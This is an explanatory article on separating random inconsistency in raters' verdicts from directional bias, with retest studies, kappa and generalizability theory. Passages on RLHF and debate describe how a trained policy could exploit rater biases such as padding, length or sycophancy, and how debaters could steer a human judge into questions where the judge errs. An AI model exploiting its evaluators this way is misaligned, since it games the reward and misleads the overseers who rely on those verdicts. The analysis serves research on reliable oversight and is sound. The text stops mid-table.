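# How to tell random inconsistency in a rater's verdicts from bias that an optimizer can exploit

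## What are occasion noise and exploitable bias?

People who judge the same thing twice often give different verdicts. Suppose a professional grader of chatbot answers approves an answer on Monday and rejects the identical answer on Thursday. The reversal alone shows very little. Her verdicts may simply vary from day to day, which is called occasion noise, and a few more readings would average it out. Or something about how the answer was presented on Monday may have pushed her towards approval, and whoever writes the answers could learn to do it again. This is exploitable bias, under conditions that need to be specified.

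A rater is a person or model that gives a verdict on an item. The item can be an essay, an insurance file or a pair of chatbot answers, and the verdict can be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two options. An occasion is a particular time at which the rater judges the item, along with the circumstances of that time that are unrelated to the item, such as the hour, the rater's mood and the items judged just before. Occasion noise is the variation in one rater's verdicts on the same item from one occasion to another, with no consistent direction.

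### The error equation

The vocabulary for the random part comes mostly from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision-making scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. By noise they mean unwanted variability, judgments that ought to agree and don't. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that bias is the average of the errors, that noise is their variability, and that the two combine as follows:

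mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose one rater scores the same essay on five different days, and the correct score is 70 out of 100. She gives 72, 78, 74, 80 and 76. Her errors are 2, 8, 4, 10 and 6, which average 6, so her bias is 6. The errors differ from that average by −4, 2, −2, 4 and 0. Her noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which is the square root of the average squared deviation, √8, or about 2.8. The squared errors are 4, 64, 16, 100 and 36, and their average is 44, which equals the bias squared (36) plus the noise squared (8). This equality always holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation, and the deviations average zero, so the cross term disappears when the squared errors are averaged.

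This example has one rater and one essay, so all the noise is occasion noise. More readings would give a more precise estimate of her average score, but that average would still be around 76, six points too high.

In the error equation, bias is the average error, but psychologists also use the word for a mental mechanism, such as a tendency to overrate whatever one read first. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) point out in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer specialists, that a psychological bias produces statistical bias when everyone shares it and noise when it takes different forms in different people.

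### Level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write mainly about system noise, the disagreement among people whom an organisation treats as interchangeable. They first divide it into level noise and pattern noise, whose squares again add up: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference between level noise and pattern noise with two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. Judge A is tougher on average than Judge B, and that stable difference is level noise. The judges would also rank the ten cases differently, because A is easier on some offences and B is harder on others. This is pattern noise, which is the largest source of noise in many cases, according to the book.

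Suppose judge A's sentences average 8 years and judge B's average 6. For one burglary their two sentences average 5 years, so their general levels would predict 6 from A and 4 from B. Both instead give 5, which is a year less than expected for A and a year more than expected for B. These differences are the pattern errors. They sum to zero for each judge and for each case, but, as Hai-Jew (2023) quotes from the book in *Book review*, they do not cancel in the calculation of noise, because the calculation squares them.

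A may always go easy on burglars, in which case her leftover of minus one year is stable pattern noise, a lasting difference in how she responds to that kind of case. Or she may have read the file on a good day, in which case it is occasion noise. We can't tell these apart if each judge sees each case only once, so the taxonomy counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise: pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise². We can begin to separate them only when the same judge reviews the same file again, and a formal variance model makes the split exact.

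Occasion noise can have causes. Kahneman told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, that judges' sentences vary with the outside temperature, and that hot days are worse for defendants. Heat shifts sentences in one direction, but over a year of hot and cool days, the changes in temperature scatter a judge's sentences around her own average. An observer who kept no record of the weather would count that scatter as occasion noise. "Random" here means unrelated to the item being judged and unpredictable to someone who doesn't know what the day was like.

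The best-known demonstration of system noise is an audit that Kahneman helped to run at a large insurance company. As he described it to the economist Steve Levitt, the company prepared some cases and had several dozen underwriters each set premiums for them. Disagreement can be measured as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by $5,500 and average $10,000, so the difference is 55%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the audit found a median difference of 55% among underwriters and 43% among claims adjusters. When 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected among experts, their median answer was 10%.

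The 55% compares different people, so it does not measure occasion noise. It could come from underwriters who each price consistently but differently from one another, or from underwriters with no lasting differences whose prices swing from week to week. The same is true of a sentencing study that Sibony and Sunstein cite, in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half. Measuring how often people contradict themselves requires showing the same person the same case twice, which researchers have done in several professions.

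### When a bias is exploitable

A directional shift occurs when a given feature of an item, or the way it is presented, moves the average verdict in a consistent direction. The shift is an exploitable bias if the item's producer controls that feature or presentation and the shift moves the verdict away from what the rater should say by some stated standard.

Each condition is needed. If a rater's scores vary with no direction, a producer can only submit again and hope for a higher one. The effect of courtroom heat has a direction, but it normally fails the condition of control because defendants don't choose the weather. If a defence lawyer had a forecast and some say over the hearing date, the same weakness in the same judge would become exploitable. Exploitability therefore depends partly on what the producer can influence, so it can't be determined by examining the rater alone. The last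 condition excludes good judgment. When a maths teacher gives higher marks to proofs without gaps, the shift has a direction and is under the student's control, but it is what the teacher ought to do.

Both kinds of error can occur when an analyst judges the same fingerprint. In an example from Kahneman that The Conversation relates, the error is noise if the analyst looks at the print twice, with no other information, and calls it a match once and inconclusive the other time. If the analyst changes the verdict after hearing that the ballistics evidence suggests a different conclusion, the error is bias. If whoever sends in the print also decides what the analyst hears about the case, the bias is exploitable, even if nobody has tried to exploit it.

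An optimizer is any process that searches for, or is trained to produce, items that receive favourable verdicts. Examples include a job applicant rewriting a letter until recruiters start to reply and an algorithm adjusting a language model towards answers that score well.

An optimizer changes which items the rater sees, so an average bias of zero on ordinary items gives little protection. Suppose a rater gives long answers 10 points too many and short answers 10 points too few. If ordinary answers are half long and half short, her average error is zero, and an audit of her overall bias would miss the problem. But a producer who writes only long answers gets 10 undeserved points every time, even though the rater scores exactly as she did before.

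An optimizer can also exploit an error that is rare. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), considers this case in debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a human settles the points on which the argument depends. The post models the human as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. Drawing enough samples from that distribution overcomes random noise. If the human is systematically wrong about a question, more samples do not help, and the protocol has to settle the matter through different questions. Assuming that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions does not rule out exploitation, because an error rate holds only for the distribution of questions on which it was measured. If people err on 1% of the questions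 they normally meet, trained debaters could still steer the argument so that most of the questions put to the human fall inside that 1%. The arithmetic is sound, but the post presents this as a theoretical possibility and reports no experiment.

When several raters share the work, their individual biases can look like noise. Kahneman remarked to Levitt that noise is produced by biases, in the sense that each judge is biased in a particular way. If one rater on a panel of two adds 8 points for bullet points and the other takes 8 off, the panel shows no average shift, and an audit would record the difference as stable pattern noise. Bullet points gain nothing on average for a producer who cannot tell which rater will read the answer, but a producer who can tell gains 8 points by using them for the first rater and avoids losing 8 by leaving them out for the second.

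### What to use as the standard

Several judgments of the same problem are enough to measure noise, as Hai-Jew quotes from the book, so no answer key is needed. Measuring bias does require one. According to the book, the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because an error presupposes a true value. Whether an answer is helpful, or better than another, is often not a matter of fact, unlike whether it states the boiling point of ethanol correctly.

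A more accurate judgment can sometimes substitute for ground truth. In the discussion under the UK AISI post, a reader asked how anyone could check an error rate by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth. The reply was that teams with more expertise and more time can answer some of them more accurately, which allows a partial check on the rate.

An easier substitute is the rater's own average verdict under neutral conditions. The experimenter shows the rater a plain version of an answer several times and averages the scores, then repeats this with one feature added, such as three sentences of padding. If the mean rises from 62 to 68, padding is worth six points with this rater. This method requires no outside authority, only the assumption that padding should earn nothing.

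This standard does not establish that 62 was right. If the answer really deserved 68, padding has moved the verdict closer to the truth by accident, and the rater looks biased relative to her own baseline even though her verdict has become more accurate. It is also not always obvious which conditions are neutral. When a rater chooses between two answers, one of them has to come first, so the best available neutral condition is an average over both orders. The premise about the feature can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Repeated readings cannot settle which of them is right about length.

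The most serious gap is that comparing a rater's verdicts with her own average can't reveal a mistake she makes under all conditions. A rater who believes a popular falsehood will approve it regardless of formatting, order or day, and producers can supply it as easily as padding. Detecting the mistake requires a standard from outside the rater.

### How verdicts train AI systems

Rater errors have drawn new attention because developers train language models on raters' verdicts, using a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a rater thinks is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters'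 preferences. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The reward model gives each answer a single number r. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

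P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The formula allows for raters who contradict themselves, since an answer with a small lead should still lose fairly often, and it treats those reversals as noise around a fixed preference. But if raters reliably prefer padded answers, the best-fitting r is higher for those answers, and the policy is then trained to increase that score.

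In *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their verdicts also predicts high scores for the cases that fool them. This is hard to fault as an argument about a perfect learner, but experiments are needed to show how much of this pattern a real reward model learns and how far a real policy exploits it. Lambert lists several rater biases that can pass into the finished model, including preferences for length, certain formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

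A rater's temporary state can also create bias that an optimizer can exploit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters who work under prolonged strain. If the effects of strain are independent across raters and over time, and centred on a stable preference, they act like extra label noise and average out as the data grow. If strained states are common for a long period and push verdicts the same way, aggregation does not remove the effect, even when the raters are independent of one another. Although the policy cannot control how strained the raters were, it can produce the wording that strained raters over-reward. The paper proposes intense emotional validation as a candidate. It offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not measure the effect.

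In RLHF, which is now one part of a longer training process, the rater is often a language model rather than a person. This language-model judge receives an item with instructions and returns a score or a choice. Lambert reports that academic studies find preference data from models performs about as well as human data, while leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. He also says that developers commonly set the judge's sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters its output, to zero so that its ratings vary less. This reduces noise, but Sibony and Sunstein point out that algorithms in general can remove noise and still add bias from the data behind them.

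### Four raters

Four imaginary raters show how the two properties combine. Each scores one answer four times, then scores it four more times with useless padding added. The standard for each rater is their own average score for the plain version, which is 60 for all four.

| Rater | Plain version | Padded version | Occasion noise (standard deviation) | Average shift from padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
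| Ana | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 52, 68, 57, 63 | 63, 57, 68, 52 | 6 | 0 |
| Carla | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 0 | +10 |
| Dev | 57, 68, 52, 63 | 73, 62, 78, 67 | 6 | +10 |

Ana is consistent and Ben constantly contradicts himself, but padding doesn't raise the scores either of them gives. Carla never contradicts herself on an identical item, but she gives ten extra points for padding. She and Ana would both get a perfect mark for self-agreement, which is the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same verdict both times.

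A single comparison can hide Dev's bias. His second readings gave the plain answer 68 and the padded one 62, which would suggest that padding hurts. An optimizer that submits thousands of answers will still find the ten points that padding adds on average. If the pass mark is 65, the grader who approved an answer on Monday and rejected it on Thursday could be Ben or Dev, and showing that grader the identical answer again, however many times, will not reveal which.

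## How often do people contradict their own earlier verdicts?

Researchers measure how often raters contradict themselves by having them judge the same items twice, far enough apart that they have probably forgotten their first answers. A rater's baseline flip rate is the share of her verdicts that change even though the item and the conditions are the same. If she agrees with herself 74% of the time, her baseline flip rate is 26%.

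*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people label text the same way twice. Crowdworkers in the United States labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. In two tasks, they decided whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. In the other two, they decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and whether an expression refers to anything, as "it" does in "it barked" but not in "it rained". Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

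Those 16 raters repeated 74.2% of their own labels on average, while two different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time. A rater therefore disagreed with her own earlier labels about three-quarters as often as she disagreed with someone else's. Self-agreement ranged from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for the referring-expression task. Every rater's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless workers can't explain the result. An earlier study of hate-speech labels by some of the same researchers, on the same platform and over a similar interval, found self-agreement of 74.5%.

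The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so self-agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher than 74.2%. They acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may be due to inattention.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree by looking at both agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with her own earlier verdicts. If raters differ from one another but each repeats her own verdicts, they probably hold different opinions. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or hard. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers agreed with each other little better than chance on two of the four tasks, and the marks they used after settling their differences did not predict either kind of agreement.

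Computational linguists rarely measure how often raters contradict their own earlier verdicts. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the field's main archive, which holds more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported self-agreement, or less than 0.07%. They note that many of the other papers had no use for the measure. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and none considered that a rater's inconsistency might be informative rather than just a flaw in the data.

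### Preferences between AI answers

The verdicts that matter most for training language models are choices between two answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies to repeat such choices. In it, 87 people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to personal facts about the user and one without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

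They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). When they had first called one answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had first called one answer slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%).

Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, which they aren't with only ten people, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A second verdict of "about the same" also counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to neutral rather than reversals. But much about the study made consistent verdicts more likely. The interval was short, the participants knew the questions because they had asked them, and the researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially. The researchers considered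 the slight preferences too unreliable to use in their later experiments.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared each person's ratings of similar items, not identical ones. A rater may have had a good reason to treat two similar items differently, so the results do not give a flip rate. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

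Removing the inconsistent raters shifted the averages, which suggests that these raters lean in a particular direction as well as being erratic. If they had only scattered around the same average as everyone else, removing them would have changed the averages little, provided that each prompt had enough raters. The shift alone doesn't show whether they use the scale differently, hold different views or pay less attention.

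Ghafouri and colleagues go further, concluding that some recorded preferences are not preferences at all. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave essentially random answers on some issues, apparently because they had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and worse answers more reliably reflect real preferences.

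### Do experts do better?

Fingerprint examiners sometimes contradict their own earlier verdicts. They compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decide that the two match, that they come from different fingers, or that no conclusion is possible. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before, and they were given no information about the case that might have swayed them. Although the pairs were deliberately challenging, the examiners repeated about nine in ten of their "match" verdicts and about nine in ten of their "different fingers" verdicts. Most changes were to or from an inconclusive verdict, so examiners who changed their verdicts were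 usually unsure whether the evidence was sufficient, and seldom reversed a firm conclusion.

The researchers also retested examiners on 226 pairs that they had wrongly excluded, which means they had judged two prints from the same finger to be from different fingers. The examiners repeated the mistake on 30.1% of these pairs, so most of the errors did not recur. But on 792 other same-finger pairs, which the examiners had not wrongly excluded the first time, they made the mistake on only 3% at the retest. Examiners were thus about ten times as likely to wrongly exclude a pair if they had done so before, which would not happen if such errors fell at random on all pairs. Apparently, some pairs are misleading and some examiners exclude too readily.

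*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports a much larger retest, from a worldwide course for 751 pathologists. They learned to judge how many cells in a tumour sample carry a protein called PD-L1, and scored the same 15 samples on two days. Across 4,441 repeated assessments, their verdicts on whether a sample reached a 1% cutoff matched 95.9% of the time, and those for a 50% cutoff matched 91.4%. The high figures come from people who had just been taught a common procedure and may have remembered some samples.

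Without such a narrow question, pathologists are less consistent on difficult categories. When they reread breast biopsies after many months, they usually repeat a diagnosis of invasive cancer, but repeat a diagnosis of atypia, which lies between harmless tissue and cancer, only about half the time.

Experienced professionals can contradict their own earlier estimates. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software developers to estimate the hours needed for 60 programming tasks, in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks came up twice. The larger of a developer's two estimates for the same task was on average 71% higher than the smaller, with a median of 50%. One developer estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30.

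The estimates also varied in no consistent direction. Of the 42 pairs in the published table, the second estimate was higher than the first in 18, lower in 17 and the same in 7. A manager who resubmitted a task hoping for a lower estimate would have got a higher one about as often as a lower one. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, so the developers still had a fair idea of which tasks were large.

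Wine judges may be the least consistent of the professionals. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year by hiding three samples from the same bottle among 30 wines. Only about 10% of the judges placed all three samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges tended to be more consistent about wines they disliked.

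There is surprisingly little evidence from medicine as a whole. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, reviewed 14 studies and found occasion noise in only three. In one, trainees made decisions while distracted, which suggests a possible cause but doesn't show how often doctors reverse themselves. In another, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases at different times. They changed fewer than 10% of their answers on two cases, 10% to 29% on 13, and 30% or more on four, including one above 40%.

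### Close calls

The same surgeons were thus consistent on some cases and inconsistent on others. Experiments with gambles can test why, because the researcher controls how close the two options are. In *Noise in Cognition*, a review of this work, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that people who see the same two gambles again reverse about 25% of their choices when the gambles have similar expected values (average payoffs).

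The rate is far lower when one gamble is plainly better. Suppose one gamble offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Anyone who prefers more money has reason to choose the first. With pairs like this, people were inconsistent in 2.39% of cases in one study and 5.48% in another. Slips, such as pressing the wrong key, would be about equally common whether or not one gamble was plainly better. They may therefore explain reversals in a few per cent of cases, but the rest must come from how people weigh the options.

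A little algebra shows how strongly closeness matters. Suppose a rater chooses answer A with probability p each time, independently of what she chose before. She reverses herself if she picks A and then B, or B and then A, so

probability of a reversal = 2p(1 − p)

The maximum is 50%, when she is choosing by coin toss. A reversal rate of 25% corresponds to a p of about 0.85, which is a fairly clear preference. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability of preferring one of them, gives these rates:

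| Difference in score | Chance of preferring the better answer | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

The rater is equally noisy in every row, yet a researcher could report a self-agreement of 61% for this person by choosing pairs one point apart, or 96% by choosing pairs four points apart.

The fingerprint data fit this pattern. Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated as obvious, easy or of medium difficulty, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult. All the examiners had at first agreed on whether to declare a match for 257 of the same-finger pairs. On retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on 2 of those pairs, compared with 44 of the 132 pairs on which examiners had first disagreed. Ulery and colleagues conclude that much of the inconsistency comes from forcing a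 continuous range of evidence into separate categories, so that a slight change in how an examiner sees a borderline print can change the verdict. At the opposite extreme from these borderline cases, raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two AI answers were and sometimes received two identical answers without warning. In the first round, they gave the identical pairs the top score all 16 times.

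Some changes of verdict are systematic drift rather than noise. People who face the same gambles repeatedly, for example, drift towards the less risky ones. Sanborn and colleagues report that more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent in an analysis that allowed for this drift. The pathologists may have drifted too, since at the 1% cutoff they moved 107 assessments from positive to negative on the second day and only 73 the other way. A raw flip rate counts both drift and occasion noise, so it can overstate the noise.

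### Agreement by chance

Percentages from different tasks are also hard to compare because some agreement is due to luck. A rater who approves 95% of answers at random, without reading them, will agree with herself about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

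κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The retest by Ulery and colleagues included 645 repeated judgments of prints from different fingers, with these results:

| First verdict | Retest: no conclusion | Retest: exclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conclusion | 128 | 47 | 175 |
| Exclusion | 44 | 426 | 470 |
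| Total | 172 | 473 | 645 |

The examiners gave the same verdict both times in 128 + 426 = 554 cases, or 85.9%. To find the chance agreement, imagine that they had used each verdict as often as they did but handed them out at random. They reached no conclusion 27.1% of the time at first and 26.7% at the retest, so both verdicts would be "no conclusion" in 0.271 × 0.267 = 7.2% of cases. Both would be exclusions in 0.729 × 0.733 = 53.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 60.7%, after rounding, and

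κ = (0.859 − 0.607) / (1 − 0.607) = 0.64

The examiners' agreement with their own earlier verdicts was a little under two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They changed their minds about equally often in each direction, 47 times in one and 44 in the other.

The same calculation changes how the pathologists' two results compare:

| Repeated verdict | Self-agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
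|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints: exclusion or no conclusion | 85.9% | 61% | 0.64 |
| PD-L1: 1% cutoff | 95.9% | 68% | 0.87 |
| PD-L1: 50% cutoff | 91.4% | 51% | 0.83 |

The pathologists changed their verdicts twice as often at the 50% cutoff as at the 1% cutoff, but kappa was only slightly lower at 50%. About four-fifths of the verdicts at the 1% cutoff were positive, so chance alone would have produced more agreement there.

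Consistency also depends on the number of categories. When the fingerprint examiners had to say only whether a mark was good enough to support a match, they repeated 89.7% of their verdicts. Splitting the negative verdicts into marks that could still rule someone out and marks of no value reduced this to 84.6%, with the same examiners and prints.

Chance agreement may also affect the comparison between the four text-labelling tasks. The offence and referring-expression tasks had two labels each, and the sentiment and entailment tasks had three. Abercrombie and colleagues found higher self-agreement on the two-label tasks and suggested that those items were easier. But if raters had used all the labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50% with two labels and 33% with three. Kappa would then be about 0.49 for offence and 0.54 for sentiment, which reverses their order. The raters surely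 didn't use the labels equally often, so these aren't estimates of the real kappas, but they show that correcting for chance could change the ranking.

Some results can't be put on a common scale because they aren't shares of repeated verdicts. The 71% for software estimates is the average size of a discrepancy, and the 10% for wine is a share of judges.

Kappa depends on how often raters use each label, and it treats a small change of mind the same as a complete reversal. It also doesn't adjust for how close the calls are, so a set of borderline items will still produce a low value. Ulery and colleagues preferred raw percentages for their main results because any correction for chance requires assumptions about what random decisions would look like.

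Even after this correction, self-agreement differs greatly between questions. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024), one person sorted 339 news texts into 17 topics twice, with a self-agreement of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the work between five weeks and ten months later. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low values. However, one expert's results may not be typical of other people.

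### What is an ordinary flip rate?

People change roughly a quarter to a third of their verdicts on disputed texts and on choices between AI answers. Trained specialists with a well-defined question change about 5% to 15%. Within any one set of items the range is much wider, from almost no changes on obvious items to about half on the most finely balanced ones. An item's closeness to the borderline seems to matter most, but the number of categories and the clarity of the question also matter. The time between verdicts may matter less than expected. The fingerprint examiners repeated 92.2% of their verdicts on whether a mark could support a match within days, and 89.7% after seven months.

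A grader who approves an answer on Monday and rejects it on Thursday is behaving normally if the answer was near her pass mark. To detect an effect of padding, a researcher has to compare how often padding changes her verdicts with how often she changes them when regrading the same answers unaltered. The second rate could be several times too low or too high if it were measured on easier or harder answers.

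## How is the variation in verdicts divided among its sources?

A flip rate measures how often a rater changes her verdicts, but not how much of the disagreement in a set of scores comes from those changes rather than from level noise or stable pattern noise. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book on educational and psychological testing, estimates the size of each source. The older classical test theory split a score into a true score and a single random error (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*), and generalizability theory splits that error further.

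### The terms of the model

Suppose every rater in a study scores every item on several occasions. The model treats each verdict as a sum:

verdict = grand mean + item + rater + rater-by-item + occasion terms + residual

The grand mean is the average of all verdicts, and each later term is a departure from what the earlier terms predict. Suppose the grand mean is 6. One item averages 8, so its item effect is +2, and one rater averages 7, so her rater effect is +1. The predicted verdict for this rater and item is therefore 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. If she averages 8 for the item over many occasions, her rater-by-item effect is −1. If she gives it 7 today, the remaining −1 comes from the occasion terms and the residual.

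The variance of each effect is a variance component. The effects are uncorrelated, so the components add up to the total variance. Brennan notes that none of this requires the scores to follow a bell curve.

| Component | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Item | Some items get higher verdicts than others from raters in general |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter than others (level noise) |
| Rater-by-item | Raters have lasting differences over particular items (stable pattern noise) |
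| Occasion | All raters are stricter on some days |
| Item-by-occasion | All raters change their view of a particular item |
| Rater-by-occasion | One rater is stricter about everything on some days |
| Residual | One rater changes her view of one item, or something unmeasured intervenes |

The last four components all make a rater contradict herself, so a study that only compares her first and second verdicts on an item counts them together as occasion noise.

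*Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) uses invented data to show the difference between the rater and rater-by-item components. Four observers time five soldiers as they load, unjam and unload a revolver. The observers' average times differ little (a component of 2.45), but the soldier-by-observer component is larger (8.75), so one observer may time a soldier as faster than his comrade and another as slower. The soldier-by-occasion component is also large (9.55), but soldiers really can be faster one week than the next. A written answer stays the same, so if its grade changes when raters regrade it, the change comes from the raters or their circumstances.

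### Estimating the components

Two raters score three items twice each:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5, 7 | 8, 6 | 7, 9 | 7 |
| Rater B | 3, 1 | 4, 6 | 9, 7 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

We calculate occasion noise from the repeated verdicts. The sample variance of two numbers is half their squared difference. Every pair here differs by 2, so the occasion component is 2²/2 = 2.

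To estimate the rater-by-item component, we first average each pair of verdicts, which gives 6, 7 and 8 for A and 2, 5 and 8 for B. We then subtract the value we would predict from the item and rater averages alone. Item 1 is two points below the grand mean of 6 and A is one point above it, so the prediction for A on item 1 is 5. A's actual average is 6, which leaves a difference of +1. A's three differences are +1, 0 and −1, and B's are −1, 0 and +1. Their squares add up to 4. Dividing by 2, the number of differences that can vary freely once the averages are known, gives a variance of 2. But an average of two verdicts still contains half the occasion variance. That half is 1, and subtracting it leaves 1 for the rater-by-item component.

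The other two components need similar subtractions. The raters' averages, 7 and 5, have a variance of 2. The leftover variance of 2, divided by the three items, accounts for 0.67 of that, so the rater component is 1.33. The item averages have a variance of 4. The leftover variance, divided by the two raters, accounts for 1 of that, so the item component is 3. The components add up to 7.33, and occasion noise makes up 27% of the total.

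Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* lists the corresponding subtractions for larger designs. These designs can also separate the individual occasion terms if all raters work on the same occasions. The subtractions sometimes produce a slightly negative variance, which researchers usually set to zero. A reliable estimate needs far more than two raters and three items, but the arithmetic is the same.

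Suppose each rater had judged each item only once, so that the table held just the first number in every cell. The leftovers would have a variance of 4.7, which estimates the sum of the rater-by-item component and occasion noise. No calculation can divide that sum between the two, because every split fits the table equally well.

### The federal judges

The sentencing study that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use in *Noise* has this limitation, because each judge sentenced each case only once. In that study, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues analysed the sentences that 208 US federal judges chose for 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery and fraud. They distinguished disagreement between judges from instability in one judge's sentences over time, and said that they were studying only the disagreement.

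They divided the variance in prison terms as follows:

| Source | Share of variance in prison time |
|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% |
| Differences between judges' average sentences | 21% |
| Everything else | 34% |

(Subtractions like those above change the shares only slightly, to 46%, 19% and 35%.)

Clancy and colleagues call the 34% "interaction effects." But each judge sentenced each case only once, so the 34% is pattern noise in the book's broad sense and includes an unknown amount of occasion noise.

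The 21% may also include the effect of the day, although it looks like pure level noise. Each judge gave all 16 sentences in one sitting, so a lenient judge in a severe mood would look like a severe judge. Repeating a few cases within the interview would not have helped, because the mood would probably have lasted until the end. Only a second interview on another day could have separated the judge's usual severity from the effect of the day.

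The study contains evidence that some of the 34% was more than momentary scatter. The researchers built the cases from seven features, such as the offence and the offender's criminal record, and balanced them so that each feature's effect could be examined separately. The 16 cases allow 15 independent comparisons, such as robbery against fraud. If the 34% were all momentary scatter, it would spread evenly over these comparisons, at about 2.3% of the total variance each. Instead, differences in how judges responded to robbery and fraud accounted for 11.7%, and differences in how they responded to a criminal record for 4.8%. So some judges were consistently harder on robbers relative to fraudsters than their colleagues were, at least during the interview.

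### How a shared bias makes raters look reliable

Researchers often summarise the components in an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that two verdicts on the same item have in common. Suppose a study of graders finds these components:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 2.0 |
| Rater | 0.5 |
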